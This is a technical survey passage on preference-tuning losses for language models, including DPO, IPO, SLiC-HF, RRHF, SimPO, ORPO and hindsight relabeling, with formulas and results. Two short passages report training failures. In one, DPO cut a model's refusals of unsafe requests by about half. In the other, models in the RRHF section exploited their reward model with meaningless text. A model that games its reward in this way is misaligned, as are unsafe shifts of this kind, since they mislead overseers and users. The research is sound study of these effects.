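Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier replaced human annotators, so the true reward was known. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. They then made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, measuring both reward and divergence from the reference model throughout training. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version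 of PPO that received the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain why PPO did worse on this task.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using human preferences that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had collected for an earlier project. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO's won 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

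GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team also asked it which summary was more concise. They then compared its choices with those of human judges, who preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4's choices matched the judges' in 67 per cent of these comparisons, about as often as the judges agreed with one another (65 per cent).

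For single-turn dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. They had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they first trained one to imitate the preferred answers. This task did not provide a real comparison with PPO, because they found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned Pythia model. As a rough substitute, they sampled 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this compute-intensive procedure or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the dataset's own preferred answers, according to GPT-4.

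The evidence that DPO could beat PPO came from two tasks, only one of which used human preferences. The team had hardly tuned DPO's settings, so the results may have understated what it could do. Performance also declined slightly late in the dialogue training, and the team asked whether DPO, too, might suffer from over-optimisation.

### When every label is certain

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed how over-optimisation can arise in DPO. Most pairs in a dataset have a single label, so the preferred answer wins every time in the data. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 100 per cent chance of winning only when the margin is infinite. Widening the margin therefore always lowers the loss, and at the optimum the dispreferred answer has zero probability. This is true for any β, so the KL penalty no longer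 restrains the policy.

Collecting a few more labels may not help. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and the data will again look unanimous.

The reward model in RLHF is trained with the same loss, and the scores that minimise it would also be infinite. In practice developers regularise the reward model so that it underfits the preference data, which keeps its scores finite and lets the KL penalty still outweigh them. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to RLHF's robustness, and that DPO loses this benefit by skipping the reward model. Stopping training early gives DPO some protection, but developers then have to judge when to stop.

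Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average log-odds that the policy's answer beats another answer. Log-odds grow without limit near certainty. Raising a chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3. IPO maximises the probability of winning itself, which can never exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. For a labelled pair, this leads to the loss

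( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, IPO's loss is zero when the log-ratios are exactly 5 apart. They are 3 apart in the worked pair, so IPO would push them further apart. If they were more than 5 apart, it would pull them closer together. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and people always prefer the first, DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 100 per cent for any β. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3 per cent when β is 0.1 and 62 per cent when β is 1.

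Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. In one problem, where three answers had a clear order of preference, DPO always gave all its probability to the top-ranked answer, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. These tests confirm the mathematics but are no evidence that IPO trains better assistants.

Others have found weaknesses in the fixed target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for requiring the same gap whether two answers are nearly equal or one is far better. The target is also relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if that model ranks a pair wrongly, IPO can reach zero loss without correcting the ranking. For example, if the reference model makes the worse answer about 400 times more likely than the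 better one (a log difference of 6), a gap of 5 still leaves it about 2.7 times more likely. IPO is still in use, though, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a training method based on it. The paper gives the same reason as Azar and colleagues, that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL penalty.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a further objection that also applies to DPO. Both losses control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from the reference model.

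### Likelihood displacement

In the last row of the table above, log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin and loss as +2 and −1, but the preferred answer becomes only 37 per cent as likely as before. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, and the pair contains no information about whether those are any good.

Several teams had already seen preferred answers become less likely during DPO training, and had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or the interaction of many examples. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the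 words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely.

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector, and each token also has a vector. The more closely a token's vector aligns with the hidden vector, the higher the token's score. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, this subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share.

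Suppose that each vector had only two numbers, the first measuring negation and the second some matter of style:

| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and the change in each token's score is its product with that difference. In this invented example, the step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 2, as it should. But it does so mainly by moving away from negation, and "Yes" gains most. (A real update also changes the tokens' own vectors, which the example ignores.)

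For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

Here H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred answers, and ⟨ , ⟩ denotes the inner product. The team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The preferred answers' probabilities rose with low-scoring pairs and fell further as scores increased among the higher-scoring pairs. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict displacement.

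Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to equally good answers. They accept that it often does, since DPO has made many models better at following instructions. To find out when displacement does harm, they tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and labelled refusals as preferred. The model already refused often, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both answers were refusals, and another model chose between them. DPO training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and for Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. These figures are for the training prompts, but refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

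Adding a supervised term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer's absolute likelihood prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. Filtering requires discarding most of the data, however, because the benefit disappeared once the team kept more than about 15 per cent of the pairs. They also observed displacement with IPO, and their analysis covers any loss that depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, including SLiC-HF's.

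Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found an ambiguity in the derivation of DPO. The KL penalty can be written as a sum over all possible answers of π_ref · t · log t, where t is π/π_ref. Summing over only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss, but this restricted problem has a very different solution. The function t · log t is lowest when t is 1/e, about 0.37. When the sum covers all possible answers, t cannot be below 1 everywhere, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. When it covers only the two answers in a preference pair, both can become less likely, and the rest of the probability can move to answers that the sum leaves out. Pipano and colleagues prove that at the restricted problem's optimum, every answer in the data has at most 37 per cent of its original probability, provided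 that some unseen answer to the prompt has at least as high a reward.

They propose replacing t · log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when t is 1, meaning the policy and the reference model agree. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, is DPO with a β that varies by answer, rising as the answer becomes less likely. When used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. This is encouraging for the theory, but it also suggests that displacement was not hurting DPO's performance much on this task.

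*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the problem to answers that are not in the training data. It attributes displacement to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward and adds a regularising term that acts mainly on very unlikely tokens. Two other papers from 2026 address pairs of similar answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, trains on them as part of a curriculum, and in the paper's own tests with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback it outperformed two versions of DPO with an extra loss term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), from September, still calls displacement a critical issue. It treats ambiguous pairs as comparisons that carry some information about the underlying goal, rather than training on them directly with a DPO-style loss.

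### How well the implicit reward generalises

The title of the DPO paper claims that a language model is "secretly a reward model". Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, examined how good a reward model it is. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, using the same pairs and loss. The explicit model computes its score from the hidden vector at the end of the answer, and the implicit model uses β · log(π/π_ref). They compared the models' accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward.

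In a small experiment, they wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so training had taught the implicit models to rank the paraphrases backwards.

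The explanation is similar to the one for displacement. When training raises the explicit reward of one answer, it also raises the reward of others with similar hidden vectors, which tend to have similar meanings. The implicit reward, however, depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Because probabilities must sum to one, making one wording more likely can make a different wording of the same thought less likely.

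The team then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real datasets. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
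| RewardMATH | Unseen RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward models did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, they did as well or better, in one case by 10 points. The common claim that implicit rewards generalise worse therefore holds for new wordings but not for every kind of unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues do not explain the advantage on new subjects.

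An implicit model can evidently learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Others had suggested that it is at a disadvantage because it must learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for the explicit one, yet it never produced a correct route.

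Ranking accuracy does not measure the quality of a model's own answers. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on particular tokens may be one reason DPO falls behind RLHF, but they did not compare the text that the two produce. Rafailov and colleagues did, and DPO's summaries were still better than PPO's when the test moved from Reddit posts to news articles. That shift changes the subject matter more than the wording, so their result does not contradict that of Razin and colleagues.

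## Ranking answers by their likelihood: SLiC-HF, RRHF and later losses

DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it has become since training began. SLiC-HF and RRHF, the other two contrastive methods Liu and colleagues cite, score an answer by its current likelihood under the policy, so comparing answers requires no reference model.

### SLiC-HF: a margin between two likelihoods

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), an earlier Google method, trained a model to give more probability to those of its outputs that most resembled a reference text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced resemblance with human preference. Their loss for one pair is

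max( 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ) − λ · log π(y_target|x)

The first term is a hinge loss, which is zero when the preferred answer's log-likelihood exceeds the dispreferred answer's by at least the margin δ, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Suppose the preferred answer has a total log-likelihood of −30, the dispreferred one has −29, and δ is 1. The preferred answer's log-likelihood is 1 lower when it should be at least 1 higher, so the loss is 2. If training moves the two values to −28.5 and −29.5, the loss falls to zero. The preferred answer is then about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and the pair has no further effect through this term.

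DPO's weight on a pair shrinks gradually but never reaches zero, whereas SLiC-HF's hinge loss gives a pair constant weight until it reaches the margin, then none. At the start of training, every pair has the same DPO loss, but a pair that the starting model already ranks correctly by the margin adds nothing to the hinge loss.

The second term is ordinary SFT on a target text, weighted by λ. It keeps the policy near its starting point, as a KL penalty would, but without a second copy of the model in memory. In the earlier SLiC work, a KL term performed about as well.

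Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of pairs. The direct variant trains on pairs from an existing preference dataset of summaries written by other models. The sample-and-rank variant draws eight summaries of each post from the SFT model, and a separate 11-billion-parameter model ranks them. One version of the ranking model scores each summary alone, by the probability it gives to the word "Good". The other compares two summaries at a time and picks the better one, in a knockout tournament that yields seven pairs. The pairwise version matched held-out human choices 73.2 per cent of the time, and the single-summary version 71.3 per cent.

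The task was summarising Reddit posts, with the 64,000 human comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. These win rates are the percentage of summaries that the pairwise judge preferred to the human-written ones, which averaged 27 words:

| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 45.0 | 23.6 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the dataset's preferred summaries | 51.7 | 31.2 |
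| SFT, then more SFT on the best of eight samples | 65.4 | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9 | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 86.2 | 38.0 |

The model that judged the summaries in this table also ranked the training samples, so the last row partly measures how well the policy learned to produce summaries that this model ranks highly. However, a human test on 100 posts supports the ordering. Raters chose the sample-and-rank summary as the best of four 73 per cent of the time, the human-written one 13 per cent, and each of the two SFT models' summaries 5 per cent.

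Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with reinforcement learning by using the published summaries of the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from Stiennon's project. Raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries 66 per cent of the time when the pairwise judge had ranked the training samples. With the single-summary judge the figure was 56 per cent, which was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were also a few words longer, and at equal length the two methods did about equally well. The teams had used different architectures and different judges, so the result compares two finished systems more than two losses. It is clearer that SLiC-HF needs less memory, because all the sampling and ranking happens before training, and only one network then has to be held in memory, where PPO held four of the same size.

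### RRHF: several answers in order

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, start from any number of answers to a prompt. These may come from the model itself, from other models or from people. Each answer has a reward rᵢ, and the policy scores it by its average log-likelihood per token:

pᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · log π(yᵢ|x)

The ranking loss adds up max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ) over all pairs in which answer i has the lower reward. If the preferred answer averages −1.5 per token and the dispreferred one −1.2, the loss is −1.2 − (−1.5) = 0.3. The loss has no margin, so it reaches zero as soon as the two scores are equal. Only the order of the rewards matters, not their size. A second term applies SFT to the answer with the highest reward, and the total loss is the unweighted sum of the two terms.

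The main experiments used HH-RLHF and 7-billion-parameter models, mainly Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had six answers, four sampled from the starting model and two from the dataset. A public reward model trained on the same dataset scored both these answers and those of the trained models. RRHF raised Alpaca's average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, the same as PPO, and to −0.96 when the four answers were sampled differently. Human judges compared 100 pairs of answers from the PPO model and the RRHF model that scored −1.03. RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48, which is a draw, although the paper says it outperformed PPO.

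Without the ranking loss, the average reward was −1.14, so imitating the best answer accounted for only a small part of the gain. The quality of the candidate answers mattered more than the choice of starting model. When Yuan and colleagues trained on the dataset's two answers alone, three different starting models all ended at −1.31, which was worse than Alpaca's score before this training. In the experiments with answers sampled in advance, the trained model's average reward came close to the average reward of the best candidate for each training prompt. The team concluded that RRHF teaches a model to produce in one attempt an answer about as good as the best of n samples.

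That limits the method, and sampling new answers during training removes the limit. In one such run the reward jumped to 0.34, but the answers had become friendly, meaningless strings of thanks. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86 and restored sensible text, but it required a reference model and another coefficient to tune. Similarly, on the film reviews that Ramamurthy's team had used, sampling new answers without the penalty raised the sentiment score to 0.99, and the model recommended a "great film" regardless of the opening. A fixed set of candidates thus partly substituted for the missing KL penalty, since the policy could not find and reinforce new ways of exploiting the reward model.

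### Where the rankings came from

Most of the experiments in these two papers use some form of reward, although Liu and colleagues call the contrastive family reward-free. SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant depends on a judging model trained on human preferences, and RRHF's main results depend on a trained reward model. For another model, Wombat, ChatGPT scored the candidate answers on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety.

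SLiC-HF's direct variant comes closest, because its training pairs come only from human labels. But its summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues still used the ranking model to choose which checkpoint to keep. The 82.9 per cent in the table is for that checkpoint.

Neither loss requires a reward model in principle, since both need only a ranking of the answers, which people could supply. If developers do use a reward model, it scores a fixed set of answers once, and they can unload it before training. Ranking answers with a model also weakens two of the contrasts that Liu and colleagues draw between the families. A contrastive method with a ranking model can use prompts that no annotator has labelled, and the policy doesn't train directly on the annotators' errors, although it does inherit the ranking model's.

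### Total or average likelihood

SLiC-HF compares total log-likelihoods and RRHF compares averages, which matters whenever two answers differ in length. Every token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers have low totals. Take a preferred answer of 40 tokens averaging −1.0 and a dispreferred one of 20 tokens averaging −1.5:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
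| Total log-likelihood (SLiC-HF, δ = 1) | −40 | −30 | 11 |
| Average log-likelihood (RRHF) | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The model already ranks the pair correctly by average log-probability but is far off by total log-probability. If only the preferred answer's probability changed, its average would have to rise to about −0.73 for the totals to satisfy the margin. Training on totals can therefore inflate the probability of long answers merely to offset their length.

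Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, put the average into a logistic loss like DPO's and added a margin γ:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

With β at 2 and γ at 1, SimPO's loss on the RRHF pair of −1.5 and −1.2 is 1.78. If training swapped the two averages, RRHF's loss would be zero, but SimPO's would still be 0.91 because the lead of 0.3 per token is less than γ/β, or 0.5. SimPO's loss keeps falling as the lead grows past 0.5, but more and more slowly.

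The argument for using average likelihood in SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is that it approximates what guides a model when it writes, whereas DPO's implicit reward does not. In nearly half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the dispreferred answer had the higher average likelihood. SimPO makes the rankings by reward and by average likelihood the same by definition. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes DPO as often violating this agreement.

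Meng and colleagues measured the effect of removing the normalisation on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own and a correction offsets its bias towards long answers. For a Mistral 7B model they had fine-tuned themselves, the corrected win rate fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, the answers became a quarter longer, and many were repetitive. For Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, the win rate fell from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent even though the answers became slightly shorter on this benchmark, so verbosity does not explain all of the harm. Training without normalisation also led the model to give the rejected answer a higher average likelihood when the preferred answer was shorter. Removing the margin lowered the win rate less, by 4.7 points for the first model and 1.2 for the second.

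The same change to DPO, dividing its log-ratios by length, raised the first model's win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent, nearly level with SimPO, but lowered the second's from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent. Preferred answers strongly tended to be longer than rejected ones in the first dataset, but were similar in length in the second. So on the first dataset, SimPO's advantage over DPO seems to come mostly from how it handles length and hardly at all from dropping the reference model.

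Dropping the reference model cuts running time by about 20 per cent and peak memory by about 10 per cent compared with a standard DPO implementation, though computing the reference probabilities separately can give DPO the same memory saving. Dropping the model also removes the explicit restraint on drift, so the learning rate has to limit drift instead. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the highest learning rate gave the best chat score, 53.7 per cent, but accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 78.5 to 57.4 per cent. Halving the rate lowered the chat score to 44.6 per cent but kept arithmetic accuracy at 77.0 per cent. Gemma 2 showed no such trade-off, and Meng and colleagues could not say why.

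### What an SFT term adds

The ranking terms described so far only compare the likelihoods of answers, so a model can satisfy them even as both answers become less likely, as in DPO's likelihood displacement. SLiC-HF and RRHF also include an SFT term that rewards the absolute likelihood of a good answer, but SimPO does not.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, asked what SFT lacks. They fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and tracked the likelihood of the rejected ones. Both kinds of answer became more likely, since SFT does not penalise bad answers.

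Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a penalty to SFT:

SFT loss on y_w − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) ), where odds(y) = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the exponential of the average log-likelihood, roughly the typical probability of one token. For averages of −1.5 and −1.2, p is 0.22 and 0.30, the odds are 0.29 and 0.43, and the penalty is 0.92 before weighting. With λ at 0.1, the value used for Mistral, the penalty adds 0.09 to a per-token SFT loss of 1.5, so most of the loss still comes from imitation.

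ORPO can start from a pretrained model and skip the separate SFT stage, because its SFT term trains the model on the task while its penalty trains it on the preference. It needs no reference model, so it uses half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. On HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's answers above DPO's 42 per cent of the time for models of 125 million parameters, 49 per cent at 350 million and 71 per cent at 1.3 billion. The trend is encouraging, but the baselines look weak. Hong and colleagues report that their own DPO run on Llama-2 produced outputs they could not evaluate.

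The weight λ controls which half of the loss dominates. At 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them widened, much as in DPO. The model trained with the higher weight did better on role-play and the humanities but worse on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information.

Meng and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added an SFT term to SimPO. In the evaluation used for this test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7 per cent on GSM8K's arithmetic problems before SimPO training, 55.7 after it, and 64.1 when the SFT term was included. But the term also lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7 to 41.4 per cent. They conclude that losses with an SFT component preserve mathematical ability. The results for SLiC-HF (68.2) and ORPO (66.7) fit this conclusion, but RRHF lowered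 the score to 58.7 despite its SFT term. RRHF also reduced the score of a Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves from 28.1 to 4.8.

### The losses compared

In the same paper, Meng and colleagues trained identical starting models on identical pairs with each loss and tuned every method. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The last two columns use the same starting model and sampled answers, but a stronger reward model chose the pairs in the final column:

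| Loss | Mistral 7B, own SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Instruct, better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 26.9 | 33.9 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 35.6 | 46.8 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 44.7 | 53.7 |

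Every loss improved on the starting model, and DPO beat both of the 2023 alternatives in every column. ORPO's lead over DPO disappeared when DPO was better tuned. SimPO came first in every column, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced it, and the published search covered twelve combinations of SimPO's two settings and only three values of β for DPO. The sampling error is a little over one point. The measure also corrects for length, which favours SimPO. Without that correction, SimPO and DPO had the same win rate in the last column, 47.5 per cent.

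Better labels added between 7 and 11 points to each method, more than the gap between SimPO and DPO in any column. Human judgments provide some evidence for SimPO. In September 2024, a Gemma 2 model trained with it rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. This was an improvement on the original Gemma, but it doesn't show that SimPO is better than DPO, because Meng and colleagues did not enter a model trained with DPO.

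The losses differ in what they compare and what they need:

| Loss | What it compares | Form of the comparison | Reference model in the loss? | SFT term? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Total log-likelihoods | Hinge with a margin | No | Yes | Pairs from a dataset, or samples ranked by a model; target texts |
| RRHF | Average log-likelihoods | Hinge without a margin | No | Yes | Two or more ranked answers per prompt, from any source |
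| DPO | Log-ratios to the reference model | Logistic | Yes | No | Preference pairs |
| IPO | Log-ratios to the reference model | Squared distance from a fixed gap | Yes | No | Preference pairs |
| ORPO | Odds based on average log-likelihoods | Logistic | No | Yes | Preference pairs, with no earlier SFT stage needed |
| SimPO | Average log-likelihoods | Logistic with a margin | No | No | Preference pairs |

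## Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

The idea behind hindsight relabeling, keeping a bad answer and changing the instruction to fit it, comes from robotics.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate *Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER) with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm gets no reward for the shot and learns little or nothing from it. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot.

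To learn from such examples, a policy has to take the goal as an input. HER stores each step of an attempt in a memory of past experience, once with the original goal and again with a goal that the attempt did reach. Suppose the state is a row of four bits, each action flips one bit, and the task is to turn 0000 into 1011. The policy earns −1 for every step that doesn't reach the target, and it ends at 0110. If the goal is changed to 0110, the last step earns 0 and the attempt counts as a success. A policy would soon reach a four-bit target by chance, but with 40 bits there are about a trillion possible targets, and it would probably never reach the right one without relabeling. In the team's experiment, a standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it.

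They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward indicated only whether the object was at its target. The basic algorithm solved none of the three tasks without HER and all of them almost perfectly with it. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same attempt.

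HER assumes that it is easy to tell which goal an attempt reached. For a puck, that goal is the place where it stopped. This is harder for language, because an answer does not come with a description of the instruction it satisfies. HER also needs an off-policy learning algorithm, because the policy chose its actions while pursuing a different goal.

### HIR: the instruction as the goal

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies hindsight relabeling to language models. Its method, hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), treats the instruction as the goal, the question plus the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. HIR alternates between a sampling phase and a relabeling phase.

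In the sampling phase, the policy answers training questions at a temperature of 1, drawing each token with the probability it assigns to that token. This produces varied answers, many of them wrong. In the relabeling phase, a script compares each final answer with the known solution and corrects the instruction where necessary. The instruction is either "Generate a correct answer to this problem" or "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".

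Suppose we ask the policy twice for a correct answer to 17 + 26, and it writes 43 once and 33 once. Relabeling keeps the instruction for 43 but replaces the one for 33 with an instruction to generate a wrong answer. Training then makes 33 more likely after the new instruction. When people use the model, the prompt always asks for a correct answer.

HIR can also relabel part of an answer. It picks a random point in the answer, gives the model everything before that point as input, and trains it to produce the rest under an instruction that fits how the rest turned out. Zhang and colleagues wanted this to provide denser feedback, for example on each sentence or paragraph. But their script checks only the final answer, so the relabeled part always gets the same label as the whole answer. Denser feedback would require a judge that can assess individual steps.

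The loss has three parts. Write p for the instruction and q for the question, which together make up the prompt x of the earlier formulas, and number the examples in a batch:

L = L_supervised + a · L_contrastive + b · L_entropy

L_supervised = −Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | pᵢ, qᵢ)

L_contrastive = −Σᵢ log( π(yᵢ | pᵢ, qᵢ) / Σₖ π(yᵢ | pₖ, qₖ) )

L_entropy = Σₖ Pₖ · log Pₖ

The supervised part is ordinary SFT on the relabelled examples. The contrastive part compares the probability of one answer under several prompts, so that the model does not learn to give the same output whatever the instruction. DPO's loss instead compares two answers to one prompt. In a batch that contains only the two examples above, if the policy gives 33 a probability of 0.2 under both instructions, the contrastive term for that answer is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training moves these probabilities to 0.3 under "wrong" and 0.1 under "correct",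 the term falls to −log 0.75, or 0.29.

In a real batch, most of the other prompts contain other questions. On a multiple-choice task, many of those questions have the same answer, say "(A)", so the contrastive part lowers the probability of "(A)" even where it is correct. The supervised part raises it again.

In the entropy part, Pₖ is the probability of an output. The sum is the negative of the entropy, so reducing the sum keeps the policy's outputs varied and lets the next sampling phase find new answers. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 0.001. The method has no KL penalty and needs no network besides the policy.

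### The BIG-Bench experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Ten were multiple-choice tasks, such as working out who holds which ball after a series of swaps, or naming the shape drawn by a piece of code. The other two, counting objects and sorting words alphabetically, required the model to write the answer itself. For each task, the team trained a separate copy of Google's FLAN-T5-large on 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest.

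They compared HIR with PPO, which received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and with Final-Answer RL, which samples answers and imitates only the correct ones. They also fine-tuned the model on the correct answers as a reference. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the averages are computed from the paper's results for each task:

| | Untrained | PPO | Final-Answer RL | HIR | Fine-tuning |
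|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tasks | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |
| Tracking five objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking seven objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Average of the other ten tasks | 30.0 | 39.5 | 64.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 |

HIR thus led PPO by 33 points and Final-Answer RL by about 11. (The paper's introduction gives these two margins in the reverse order.)

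The comparison with Final-Answer RL is more informative because both methods ran on the same code with the same settings and differed only in that Final-Answer RL discarded the wrong answers. More than half of HIR's lead came from the two tracking tasks in the table, and its lead on the other ten tasks averaged 6 points.

HIR's lead over fine-tuning depends entirely on those two tasks. Fine-tuning did no better there than random guessing, which would score 20 per cent with five options and 14 per cent with seven. Fine-tuning used the correct answers, which contain more information than a judgement of whether the model's own answers were right, so its training probably went wrong. HIR's results on these tasks were also erratic. It scored 68.3 per cent on the seven-object task with the smaller FLAN-T5-base, but only 42.6 per cent with the larger model.

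PPO's low score is weak evidence against reinforcement learning. The team tried 16 combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient on one task and used the best combination for all twelve tasks. The chosen learning rate was the lowest of the four they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. PPO also updated only two of the network's layers, a restriction not listed in the settings for HIR.

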